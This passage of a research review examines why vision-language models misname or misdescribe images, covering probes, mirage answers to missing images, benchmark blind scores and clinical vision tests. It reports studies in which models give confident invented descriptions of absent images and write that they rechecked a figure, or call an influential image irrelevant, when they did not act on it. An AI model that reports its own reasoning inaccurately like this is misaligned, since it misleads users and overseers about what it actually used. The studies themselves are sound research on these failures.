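If one shape gives "star", "five" and "line" and another gives "circle", "round" and "line", they share one of five tokens, so the distance is 0.8. Familiar shapes and faces were further apart than unfamiliar ones from layer 4 onwards. Their vectors therefore differ in ways that correspond to words, but this does not show that the VLM uses those words to find a match.

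Teaching a VLM new names is a more direct test. Shahgir and colleagues gave ten squiggles arbitrary names and trained Qwen3-VL-2B to recognise them, on examples that did not include matching shapes between pictures. Its accuracy on the matching task rose from 29.0 percent to 62.8 percent when the names were random strings, 70.2 percent when they were human names, and 86.0 percent when they were words such as "brick" and "anchor". After training, its reasoning matched shapes by name, for example by labelling both the marked shape and option D as a brick.

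Gemma3-4B improved too, but random strings helped it most and human names least, which is hard to explain if a name works by connecting a shape with familiar words. Learning the names also gave the VLMs practice in telling the ten squiggles apart, and the similarity readout improved as well, so the names themselves may not account for all of the improvement.

VLMs can also learn to match shapes without names. After training only to match squiggles, on 1,000 pairs of pictures, Qwen3-VL-2B scored 98.7 percent on new squiggles. On mazes of medium complexity, which it had not seen in training, its score rose from 28.6 to 90.5 percent. It had no names for these shapes, and the logit lens showed less distinct words for them than after training on ordinary names. This training works because the VLM can get the right answer only by comparing the shapes, which captioning rarely requires. VLMs therefore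 seem to rely on names because of how they are trained, and their architecture allows other methods.

In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhaoning Zhang (2026) disputes that names explain the gap at all. In the squiggle task, the second picture contains an exact copy of the marked shape, so a readout that compares the right locations only has to detect identical pixels. Zhang instead trained a probe on the vector from which the VLM produces its answer. On squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41 percent of the time and the probe 64 percent. After a correction for any bias towards particular answer letters, the probe led by 21.3 points on squiggles and 19.0 on familiar shapes. Names made the task easier for both the VLM and the probe, but hardly changed the gap between them.

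This shows that having a name is not always enough to close the gap. It does not refute Shahgir and colleagues outright, because the same VLM scored only 63 percent on Zhang's familiar shapes, compared with 99.7 percent on Shahgir's, so the two versions of the task must differ in some important way.

Zhang also found that information can get lost at different points. On squiggles, the result of the comparison reached the position from which the VLM answers, but strengthening it there two- or fourfold changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. With parts of real objects, the information never reached that position. The probe there did no better than the VLM's own answers, while a readout from the image tokens did 16.3 points better than the probe.

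The VLM's errors on object parts came largely from how it compared the pictures. Zhang identified 32 attention heads through which tokens of the second picture use information from the first. The right option's tokens attended to the marked point only 1.3 times as strongly as the wrong options' tokens did. Training only these heads, which hold about 0.02 percent of the VLM's weights, raised the ratio to 1.9 and accuracy from 43.0 to 71.2 percent.

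### A decoder trained on text

Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, offers a more general explanation. Communication engineers call a decoder *mismatched* when it receives a different kind of signal from the one it was designed for. In a VLM, the language model is the decoder. It has learned to turn vectors into probable words mainly from text, and must apply the same rule to image vectors. Billa argues that it can use a difference between images only if that difference lies along a direction in which text vectors also vary.

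A perfect decoder could extract all the information in a vector. For a decoder with a fixed rule, the relevant quantity is the *generalised mutual information*, or GMI:

GMI = E[ log q(Y | Z, C) − log E′[ q(Y | Z′, C) ] ]

Z stands for the image's vectors, C for the prompt, Y for the correct next token, and q for the probability the language model gives that token. Z′ stands for the vectors of other images, and E and E′ are averages. If a VLM gives the right species name a probability of 0.4 with the right photograph and 0.1 on average with photographs of other birds, it extracts log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.1) = 2 bits. If the probability is 0.1 in both cases, it extracts nothing, even if a probe could identify the species perfectly.

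In Billa's own formula, Z′ comes only from inputs with the same correct token Y. This must be a slip, because the GMI could then never be above zero: an average of logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average. Drawing Z′ from all inputs avoids the problem, and Billa's main result still holds:

|GMI(images) − GMI(text)| ≤ (1 + e^(L·D)) · L · W

The left side is the difference between how much information the language model can extract from image vectors and from text vectors. L is the model's sensitivity, the most that a token's log-probability can change when a vector moves by one unit. D is the largest distance between any two vectors in the region the model uses. W is the average distance the image vectors would have to move for their distribution to match that of the text vectors. The formula assumes that both kinds of input come with the same prompts and correct tokens.

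The right side is only an upper limit on the loss, so a large value does not show that a VLM has lost any information. The limits are also far too large to be informative. L·D ranged from 10 to 150 in the models Billa studied, and e¹⁵⁰ is more than any possible amount of information. Measuring D over the smaller region that the vectors fill reduces the factor in brackets to between about 20 and 1,100. Billa therefore mainly uses the product L·W to rank models by how much information they should lose.

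Billa compared two Prismatic VLMs that had the same language model, projector design and training recipe but different image encoders. One used SigLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and the other used DINOv2, which learns from images alone. Billa trained probes on the projector's output and on the language model's last layer. From the projector's output to the last layer, probe accuracy for the number of objects rose by 8.2 percent of its starting value with SigLIP and by 3.4 percent with DINOv2. Accuracy for object category rose by 1.9 percent with SigLIP and did not change with DINOv2.

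The direction of these results fits the theory, but the differences are small and concern the information probes could extract, not the VLMs' answers. The ranking by L·W also fails here. The product was 53.7 for the SigLIP model and 20.2 for the DINOv2 model, so the SigLIP model should lose more.

Billa also removed particular directions from the vectors. He called a direction image-specific if the text vectors' variance along it was less than half the image vectors' variance. In the DINOv2 model, 53 image-specific directions accounted for 71 percent of the variance. Removing them reduced the model's prediction loss by 11.1 percent, so they seem to have interfered with its predictions. But removing 47 directions shared with text made almost no difference, although it should have made predictions worse if the language model depends on them.

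The clearest support comes from a speech model, Ultravox. It identified a speaker's emotion from six options 17.3 percent of the time, about chance, although a probe on its last layer scored 55.7 percent. After training on emotion questions, the model scored 61.8 percent, while the probe rose only to 63.2 percent. Training apparently taught the model to use information that was mostly there already. This agrees with the squiggle experiments, in which direct training on matching was enough.

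### Recognition that comes too late

To tell from a photograph when a landmark was built, a VLM must identify the landmark and then recall the date. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) studied similar two-step questions in language models without vision, such as "Who was the mother of the inventor of transistors?" The model identifies the inventor in its lower layers and answers the rest of the question in its upper ones. If it identifies the inventor too late, the layers that hold the next fact may already have run. Copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one often produced the right answer.

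Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, found signs of the same problem with pictures. They used only people, landmarks, paintings and logos that a VLM could name, and asked about each using either its picture or its name. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 27.6 percent of the questions correctly from pictures and 45.3 percent from names. Qwen2-VL's scores were much closer, at 43.3 and 47.6 percent. When asked for someone's spouse or parent, a VLM often named the person in the picture instead, which completes only the first of the two steps.

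To find out when identification happens, researchers replaced the image vectors at a chosen layer with those from another picture. If the VLM had already passed on the original subject's identity by that layer, the replacement should make no difference. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, the VLM mostly named the new subject when they replaced the vectors at layers up to about 20. This left few layers for recalling facts.

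Cohen and colleagues also report a result that counts against this explanation. In two related VLMs, the image vectors from the first few layers were enough to identify some subjects. This left more layers for recall, so scores for these subjects should have dropped less when a picture replaced the name. They dropped slightly more, by 18.3 points compared with 17.0 for other subjects in one VLM, and by 18.2 compared with 15.4 in the other. Early information may not help if the later tokens do not receive it until the middle layers.

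*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap. Averaged over seven VLMs, accuracy was 84.7 percent when the question named the subject and 42.1 percent when the subject was only shown in a picture. Even when the task was to add a number to a handwritten digit, accuracy was 31.3 percent with a picture of the digit and 98.7 percent with the digit in the question. The researchers kept only questions for which the VLM identified the subject and answered correctly when given the picture and the name together. This ruled out ignorance as the cause of the errors, but it favoured the named version, because the VLM had just answered each question correctly with the name, so the true gap is probably smaller.

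*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) links the gap to particular layers. When a language model reads a name, its early layers add facts about the named subject to the vectors at the name's tokens. Probes could identify the object in a picture only from the middle layers onwards in three LLaVA models, but from the start in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The three LLaVA models recalled far fewer facts from pictures than their language models did from names, while Gemma showed no drop and Qwen a very small one. Of the 14 VLMs tested, 11 did worse with pictures.

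They then ran the language model on the name and copied the output of its early layers into the LLaVA models. On questions that only the language model had answered correctly, this recovered 35 percent of the answers, compared with 16 percent when they copied the output to random positions. The early layers therefore matter, but most of the gap remained.

If the problem is that the VLM identifies the subject too late, getting it to name the subject first should help, because the name then passes through the early layers as text. When Venhoff and colleagues prompted models to reason step by step, Pixtral-12B improved from 36 to 48 percent, which closed its gap, and LLaVA-1.5-13B improved from 28 to 37. LLaVA-1.5-7B dropped from 19 to 18. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had almost no gap to close, gained 15 points, so step-by-step reasoning must also help in ways other than earlier identification.

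### Can the language model make up for weak vision?

All these explanations place the weakness in the language model, but the language model can also compensate for poor input from the encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied parts of people and animals, such as a cat's ear, which are hard to identify without seeing the rest of the body. They used the logit lens to measure how highly the word "ear" ranked at the ear's position in LLaVA-1.5-13B and other VLMs that use CLIP.

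The researchers first stopped the patches showing a part from exchanging information with the rest of the image inside CLIP. The right word ranked lower at first, but its rank recovered most of the way as the vectors passed through the language model. Blocking the exchange only in the language model made little difference, so the model normally relies on the exchange in CLIP. Blocking it in both made the right word's rank collapse. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA could fully compensate for a block in CLIP's last six layers, but not for one that also covered the first six, where the encoder extracts basic visual features. The smaller VLMs recovered less.

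This may help explain why VLMs can describe an animal well even when the encoder's vectors are poor. A patch between two eyes and a mouth is probably a nose, so the surroundings can identify it even if the patch's own vector does not. This would not work for the one marking that separates two otherwise identical warblers. However, Takishita and colleagues did not test species, and they measured the ranking of words inside the VLM rather than its answers.

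### Which explanation fits a wrong label?

The idea that VLMs fail on things without names does not explain why a VLM describes the warbler correctly and then misnames it, because both the correct species and the one the VLM gives have names. The idea could still hold if the VLM has never connected this bird's appearance with its name, as may happen with classes that are rare in its training data. In that case, the VLM should also have trouble judging whether two photographs show the same species, and teaching it a name for the species, even a made-up one, should help.

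Late identification does not explain how a VLM can describe a subject correctly without recognising it. Cohen, Ashok, Venhoff and their colleagues all excluded pictures whose subject the VLM had misidentified. Their explanation predicts that a VLM can identify a bird's species correctly but be wrong about where the bird spends the winter.

In recent VLMs, misidentification seems to be the more common fault. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four VLMs that reason at length before answering, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B, on factual questions about the subjects of pictures. On average, 76.3 percent of their errors came from identifying the wrong subject. When the question gave the subject's name instead, the VLMs answered 84.9 percent of these correctly.

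Min and colleagues also tested what kind of description helps. They took reasoning that had led to a wrong identification, inserted a sentence before the first wrong guess, and let the VLM continue. A general description of the picture raised accuracy by 2.1 points, while a distinctive clue, such as the keys that traditionally identify St Peter, raised it by 13.3. But they had kept only clues that let another model name the subject without seeing the picture. Some of the gain may therefore reflect naming from a definition, which AA could do very well.

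A model can describe a distinctive feature and still fail to recognise the subject. On another collection, when a picture contained such a clue, Qwen3.5-4B mentioned one 59.0 percent of the time but named the subject correctly only 25.9 percent of the time. For at least 33 percent of these pictures, it therefore mentioned a clue but got the name wrong. It may not have known what the clue meant, since the model that Min and colleagues used to check the clues may know more than Qwen3.5-4B does.

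The mismatched decoder explains more of the warbler case. Captions seldom mention the markings that separate one warbler from another, so a language model trained on them would learn to ignore those markings. If so, the VLM should also fail to report the markings when asked, and listing visible features first should not help it name the bird. This fits the open VLMs that Kim and Ji tested, but not GPT-4V, which named far more species correctly when it listed features first. GPT-4V could apparently describe useful details and name the species from that description, but often failed to name it directly from the picture. Its failure looks more like the two-step problem, where the fact it recalls too late is the species name.

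Billa's explanation is also hard to test, because it can attribute almost any failure to directions that text does not share. A fairer test would find the direction that separates each pair of species and measure how much text vectors vary along it, before asking the VLM to name any birds. If he is right, the VLM should confuse the pairs separated by directions along which text vectors vary little. Billa tested a related prediction in Ultravox, where he expected the kinds of information with the most speech-specific variance to weaken most inside the language model. They did not, although he compared only four kinds.

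## Can a description be right without the image being used?

To test whether VLMs detect that an image is missing, Asadi and colleagues asked Google's Gemini-3-Pro to identify the bird in a photograph, but sent no photograph. The model named a red-shouldered hawk and described the rusty-red barring on its chest, the reddish-brown patch on its shoulder and its chequered flight feathers, which are all real features of the species. They call an answer like this a *mirage*. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) also applies the term to answers about the wrong image.

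The same answer would have passed as an accurate description if someone had attached a photograph of a red-shouldered hawk. A correct description is therefore evidence that a VLM saw certain features only if the model would have written something else had those features been missing.

Asadi and colleagues asked 200 questions about images they had not supplied, in 20 categories including chest X-rays, licence plates and satellite views. GPT-5 judged the answers, and classed an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. Many answers were very specific. Gemini-3-Pro reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 said the tissue on a non-existent microscope slide was kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 said the tissue on the same slide was heart muscle. Instructing the models to base their statements on "the visual evidence", as many evaluations do,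 generally made mirages more common.

Ahmed and colleagues used black images instead of leaving the images out, and found that the open VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave mirage answers to 73.9 percent of the questions. The true rate is probably lower, because people who checked a sample of the AI judge's decisions agreed with only about 60 percent of the answers it had marked as mirages.

Ordinary training does little to prevent this behaviour. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible VLM that uses images with the best possible one that ignores them. The difference in training loss between them is

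loss without images − loss with images = I(A; V | Q)

The right side is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose nine in ten training photographs paired with the question "What colour is the banana?" show a yellow banana, and the rest show a green one. A VLM that ignores the photograph and gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 and "green" 0.1 has an average log loss only 0.47 bits per question higher than a VLM that reads the colour perfectly.

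Ordinary training data also contain no questions about missing images, so the VLM never learns to decline them. Further training on ordinary examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate on black and wrong images from 44.7 to 96.4 percent. Adding examples with such images, where the correct answer was a refusal, brought the rate down to 6.1 percent, but the VLM then also declined 22.2 percent of questions about the right image.

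### How much of a test score needs no image?

Asadi and colleagues gave three proprietary models the questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks, with and without their images. MicroVQA uses microscope images, MedXpertQA uses clinical images, and MMMU-Pro covers university subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with images, then without.

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | Guessing |
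|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 61.5 / 43.8 | 63.5 / 44.9 | 68.8 / 32.1 | 20 |
| MedXpertQA | 65.5 / 43.9 | 65.9 / 49.2 | 77.8 / 37.9 | 20 |
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0 / 47.9 | 68.0 / 49.6 | 81.0 / 44.6 | 25 |

They report that the models always scored more points without images than the images added. By their own counts, this is false for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA, where the images added slightly more. Still, every model scored far above chance without images. The wording of a question can give away its answer, some diagnoses are more common than others, and the models may have seen the questions in training.

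To test how far such clues can go, the researchers trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the benchmark, it scored higher than both the leading VLMs and human radiologists. It had been trained on the benchmark's own style of question, and the VLMs may not have been. The result therefore shows that a model can do well on the test without the images, but not that the VLMs did so.

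The instructions also affect the blind score. When researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image uses clues that it does not use when it has been told to guess. But the new instructions also asked the model to explain its choice, which could also have lowered its accuracy. Either way, a blind test can underestimate how well a model does without an image if the model is told that the image is missing.

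### Correcting the score

One remedy is to remove the questions that models can answer without seeing the image. Vo and colleagues did this with white canvases. Asadi and colleagues propose a similar method, B-Clean, which discards every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. This removed about three quarters of each of three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models on two of them.

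Many of the discarded questions may have been sound. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent, of the questions. B-Clean would therefore remove about half of a sound test.

The method also makes the remaining questions unusually hard for the models that did the filtering. On the 240 questions left in MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent with the images, below the 20 percent expected from guessing. The researchers had kept only questions that it answered wrongly without the image, so it was wrong again whenever it gave the same answer with the image. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using these scores only to compare the models that did the filtering.

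A simple correction keeps all the questions. Let s be the score with images and b the score without them. Assume that the VLM still gets every question right that it could answer blind, and let k be the share of the other questions that it gets right once it has the image. Then

s = b + (1 − b)·k, so k = (s − b) ÷ (1 − b)

GPT-5.1 scores 0.615 on MicroVQA with the images (s) and 0.438 without them (b), so k is 0.177 ÷ 0.562, or about 0.31. With the images, it could answer about 31 percent of the questions it could not answer without them, counting any correct guesses.

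The correction assumes that adding an image never turns a right answer into a wrong one. If GPT-5.1 kept only 90 percent of its correct blind answers when it received the images, k would be 0.39. Researchers who record the answer to each question can measure this share directly.

Other measures use the same two scores. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) subtracts b from s, which gives 17.7 points here. Asadi and colleagues divide b by s to get a *mirage score*, which is 71 percent here. The mirage score can be higher than the share of correct answers that owed nothing to the image. Suppose a person answers every yes-or-no question correctly by looking at the picture, and gets half of them right by guessing when there is no picture. Their mirage score is 50 percent, even though they looked at the picture every time they had one.

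None of these corrections can show whether a VLM used the image for all, some or none of the questions that it could also answer without it.

### Do VLMs ignore the images they receive?

When a VLM describes an absent image, this shows that it can invent one, but not that it ignores real images. There is good evidence that VLMs do use images, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim otherwise. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Genpei Zhang (2026) blurred whole images and measured how much the probabilities of Qwen3-VL-8B's possible answers changed. The probabilities stayed nearly the same for only 6 percent of 200 questions.

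Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for mirages in answers to questions that did come with an image. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the VLM gave the same answer in similar words without the image. This label is a weak guide, because a VLM can reach the same answer by looking in one case and guessing in the other. In one small VLM, a probe predicted the labels for radiology questions with 97.4 percent accuracy from how the image changed the model's internal vectors. But the labels depended on how little the image changed the response, so this accuracy is not very surprising. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can identify such mirages from the output alone.

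Changing the image provides better evidence. A blank image tests whether the VLM can produce the answer without a picture. A swapped image tests whether the picture's content matters. A small edit that changes the right answer tests whether the VLM uses the detail the question is about. *To See or To Please* (2026) uses a black image, random noise and an unrelated picture alongside the original, which covers the first two tests but not the third.

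Swapped images are necessary because adding a picture can affect a VLM's answers regardless of what it shows. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) asked thirteen VLMs to decide whether phrases were literal or figurative, using only the sentence. Adding a picture of the correct meaning changed 20.5 percent of their answers, and adding one of the opposite meaning changed 19.4 percent. When the two pictures led to different answers, only 37 percent of the differences were in the direction of the meaning shown. Comparing only answers with and without a picture would have made its content seem much more important than it was.

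In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, the content of the image did matter. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave mirage answers to 73.9 percent of questions when the image was black, 37.5 percent when it was a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray), and 23.7 percent when it was unrelated. The VLM detected many mismatches, but fewer when the wrong image was of the expected kind than when it was unrelated.

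### Edits that change the right answer

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used 197 pairs of images in which a small edit changed the answer to a counting question. In one pair, an ostrich had two legs in the original image and three in the edited one. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the original images but in only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for the edited image as for the original.

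About 95 percent of its correct answers therefore did not depend on the detail they reported. The VLM still made some use of the pictures, since the question "How many legs does this animal have?" does not name the animal. It apparently identified the kind of animal from the picture and supplied the usual number of legs from memory. Similarly, a VLM that recognises a warbler as a small songbird could add two dark eyes and a short beak to its description without checking for them.

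The true count was often available inside the VLM. Zhou and colleagues trained probes on each layer of the language model and looked at edited images for which the VLM gave the usual count. In 49.8 percent of these cases, a probe on an intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above one half. Later layers increasingly favoured the usual count.

Visual illusions allow a similar test, because the standard explanations of them are probably in VLMs' training data. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look different in size because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) altered each of 27 classic illusions so that the standard answer became wrong, for example by making the two central circles different sizes. They also made control pictures without the parts that cause the illusion, such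 as the surrounding circles.

In the VI-Probe test, fifteen VLMs answered two questions about each picture, whether the two things were the same and whether they were different. A model got credit only if both answers were right, so answering yes or no at random would score 25 percent. These are the percentages for five of the models.

| | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Control, original | Control, altered | R |
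|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 75.5 | 20.9 | 92.1 | 50.2 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 | 0.13 |

GPT-5's score of 4.5 percent on the altered illusions is far below chance, which shows that it kept giving the standard answer rather than guessing. Poor visual perception explains part of this failure, since GPT-5 also missed the change in nearly half of the altered controls. It doesn't explain all of it, because GPT-5 did much better on those controls than on the altered illusions.

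R is the drop in accuracy on the illusions divided by the drop on the controls. For GPT-5, it is 87.3 ÷ 44.3, or 1.97. Sun and colleagues treat a value above 1 as a sign that memory is overriding sight. A value below 1 is harder to interpret. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a low R because it handled the altered illusions about as well as the originals, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a low R because it failed on both the altered illusions and the altered controls.

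Sun and colleagues also told the VLMs to ignore prior knowledge and compare the objects carefully. On illusions of size, this raised GPT-5's accuracy on the altered pictures by 64.0 points and lowered its accuracy on the originals by 84.3 points. They conclude that GPT-5 could see the differences once it stopped relying on memory. But a model that simply switched its answer from "same" to "different" would also improve on the altered pictures and get worse on the originals. It is therefore doubtful that the instruction made GPT-5's answers depend more on the picture.

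### Blurring the relevant detail

Edits like these take a lot of work, so some researchers blur the image instead. Zhou and colleagues blurred images in seven steps, until the outlines of objects disappeared, and recorded which answers never changed. Between 28.7 and 48.1 percent of answers stayed the same at every step, depending on the VLM, averaged over twelve benchmarks.

On RePOPE, a benchmark that asks whether particular objects are present, overall accuracy fell from 92.7 to 56.8 percent at the strongest blur. About half of the answers stayed the same, and 93.3 percent of these were correct. These unchanged answers do not necessarily mean that VLMs get many answers right without using the image. A VLM that uses the clear image, but answers "no" whenever it cannot make anything out, would produce similar results if about half of the correct answers are "no". Its original "no" answers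 would stay the same and would mostly be right.

Zhang's main experiment was more precise, because it blurred only the part of the image that the question asked about. For "Is there a spoon in the image?", one program located the spoon, a second traced its outline, and the blur covered only that area. Zhang then measured how much this changed the VLM's probabilities for the next token:

VSI = ∑ p(token | image) · log [p(token | image) ÷ p(token | blurred image)]

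VSI stands for Visual Sensitivity Index, and Zhang counted values below 0.05 as insensitive. The probabilities can still change somewhat at such values. For example, if "yes" falls from 90 to 80 percent and "no" rises from 10 to 20, the VSI is about 0.04. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, between 40 and 97 percent of the questions fell below the threshold.

Zhang also selected 83 questions for which Qwen3-VL-8B had a low VSI. Probes on the six VLMs' encoders distinguished the blurred images from the clear ones 72 to 79 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). But blurring the images changed the VLMs' most probable answer for only 2 to 11 percent of the questions. Zhang concludes that the encoders register the blur but the language models fail to use this information.

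However, an unchanged answer is not necessarily a failure. A blurred spoon next to a bowl may still look like a spoon, so a VLM could detect the blur and still be right to give the same answer. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered nearly 90 percent of the questions in the lowest fifth by VSI. Removing the spoon and filling in the table behind it would be a better test, because the correct answer would change.

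### Statements about looking

A VLM's own comments about an image are also weak evidence that it used the image. VLMs that reason at length often write things like "let me check the figure again". In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a sentence like this to a VLM's reasoning about one image and swapped the image for a similar one with a different answer. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly when it saw only the second image, but 34.1 percent after a swap. When a user's message asked it to look again after the swap, it scored 85.4 percent. The VLM could therefore see the second image well enough to answer most of the questions, but writing that it would check the figure did not reliably make it do so.

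An image can also influence a model's answer without the model acknowledging it. Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Heart Means Recursion*, added pictures of simple coloured shapes to a programming problem and found that some shapes changed how often VLMs chose a particular type of solution. When a shape had this effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model still dismissed it as irrelevant in 71.5 percent of its written reasoning.

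## Do models also recognise what they cannot describe?

In the reverse of the warbler case, a VLM would recognise an object but get its visible form wrong. The best-known evidence of this kind comes from Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs, psychologists at the University of Auckland, who gave three commercial VLMs the sort of tests a neurologist might give a stroke patient.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in late 2024. Of their 51 tests, 29 came from clinical batteries, including one by Riddoch and Humphreys, who studied H.J.A. The other 22 came from experimental psychology. The tests contained 1,586 images, and few of these can have been in the VLMs' training data, because the researchers scanned them from test booklets that are not online or generated them with a program. They compared the VLMs with published scores of healthy adults for 24 tests,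 and recruited 60 people online as the comparison for the other 27.

The VLMs did slightly better than people at recognising objects, even from an outline or a silhouette. They did much worse at judging which of two lines was longer, whether two lines had the same slant, or which of two blobs matched a third. Clinicians usually call a score a significant deficit if it is more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. By that standard, GPT-4o and Claude had deficits on 18 of the 50 tests with suitable norms, and Gemini on 16. A healthy person would score that low on about one test in 50 if healthy people's scores were normally distributed.

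Some of these deficits may be smaller than they sound. Several tests had only five questions, and healthy people rarely get any of them wrong. Suppose 95 percent of people score 5 out of 5 and the rest score 4. The average is then 4.95 and the standard deviation 0.22, so a single mistake counts as a clinical deficit. But single mistakes would not explain all the deficits, since all three VLMs scored below chance on two tests of matching hidden or partly covered shapes.

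A more serious problem is that the tests of recognition mostly required naming, while the tests of simpler abilities mostly required comparing, so the VLMs might just be better at naming. The tests of letters and simple shapes help here, because they required naming throughout. The VLMs did as well as people when the letters or shapes stood apart, but much worse when the same ones overlapped, so the overlap must have caused the drop.

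The superhuman recognition scores of VLMs may partly reflect an advantage in naming, since VLMs have enormous vocabularies and never get tired. A person may know what a silhouette shows but fail to find the word, and the scoring counts this as an error.

In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study*, Storrs suggests that a person with these scores would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, a broad term for trouble interpreting shapes and patterns. But people with that condition usually also have trouble recognising objects. She knows of case reports of people who recognise real objects but struggle with geometric shapes or overlapping figures, and calls this "an incredibly rare pattern of deficits in a human".

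### BlindTest and the models that came after it

A few months before the Auckland tests, *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) reported similar failures on BlindTest, a set of seven tasks with simple shapes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| | Average of four VLMs | Best VLM | Guessing |
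|---|---|---|---|
| How often two lines cross | 56.8 | 75.4 | 33.3 |
| Whether two circles touch or overlap | 86.7 | 93.6 | 50 |
| Which letter of a word has a ring round it | 79.4 | 87.9 | 5.8 |
| Number of overlapping circles | 39.4 | 66.5 | 20 |
| Number of overlapping pentagons | 31.0 | 77.7 | 20 |
| Number of nested squares | 75.0 | 92.1 | 25 |
| Rows and columns of a grid | 47.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 |
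| Coloured paths between two stations | 48.9 | 58.2 | 33.3 |

The models averaged 58 percent overall, and the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78 percent. The researchers expected people to score 100 percent, which seems close to right for most of the tasks, but they did not measure it.

Most of the VLMs did better when the researchers moved the shapes apart, so the models clearly understood the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted overlapping circles correctly 66 percent of the time and separate circles 100 percent of the time. All four models could spell out a word that had a red ring around one letter, but when asked which letter was ringed, they often named the one next to it.

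To find out whether the information was missing, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained linear probes on the encoders of two small open VLMs, for the line-crossing and two-circle tasks only. The probes were right at least 99.5 percent of the time, while the VLMs were right between 33 and 84 percent of the time, depending on the model and task. Unlike the VLMs, the probes had learned from thousands of labelled pictures of exactly these two kinds. But a probe trained only on circles that nearly touched or barely overlapped also classified circles at other distances perfectly, so it had not just memorised its examples. For these two tasks, at least, the encoders captured the necessary detail, but the language models did not reliably use it to answer correctly.

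All these models are now old. Small VLMs still do badly on BlindTest. Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, a leaderboard that collects scores from elsewhere, lists 61.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 40.2 for GPT-5 Nano in April 2026. The largest models have improved much more. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on 55 benchmarks, including BlindTest, and grouped the results by ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 percent on spatial reasoning about flat pictures, where people scored 95.8. It was still behind people at counting, with 82.7 against 94.0 percent, and further behind on the benchmarks grouped as visual recognition, with 77.0 against 98.9. If those averages are a fair guide, the best model no longer fits the 2024 profile of excellent recognition and poor spatial judgement. They may not be, because the researchers preferred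 benchmarks that are still hard for current models, and a low score on a hard recognition test is weak evidence of how well a model recognises a banana in silhouette.

Large models still do badly on newer tests of simple vision. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* reports that GPT-5 and other models that had done well on earlier tests with simple shapes barely beat guessing on two tasks that require comparing distant parts of a picture or following a line. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1 percent on 85 questions, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, answered 9 correctly. No model solved any of the five questions about the order in which lines cross.

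*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, using only questions that three people had all answered correctly. A model was counted as right if one of its three attempts was right. Astra scored 65.6 percent overall, the highest of the eight. It scored 84.0 percent on tracing lines but only 27.5 percent on counting, still the highest counting score of any model tested. The scores are low partly by design, because Su and colleagues had removed questions that models already found easy. Some of the counting is also laborious. One picture contains 106 rings of the same colour, and Astra's three answers were 56, 78 and 121.

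### Recognising a thing and misreporting its form

A truer reverse of the warbler case would be a single picture in which a VLM recognises the thing but describes it wrongly. The examples above don't quite show this, because a VLM that names a banana from its outline and then misjudges the lengths of two lines has failed on a different picture from the one it recognised.

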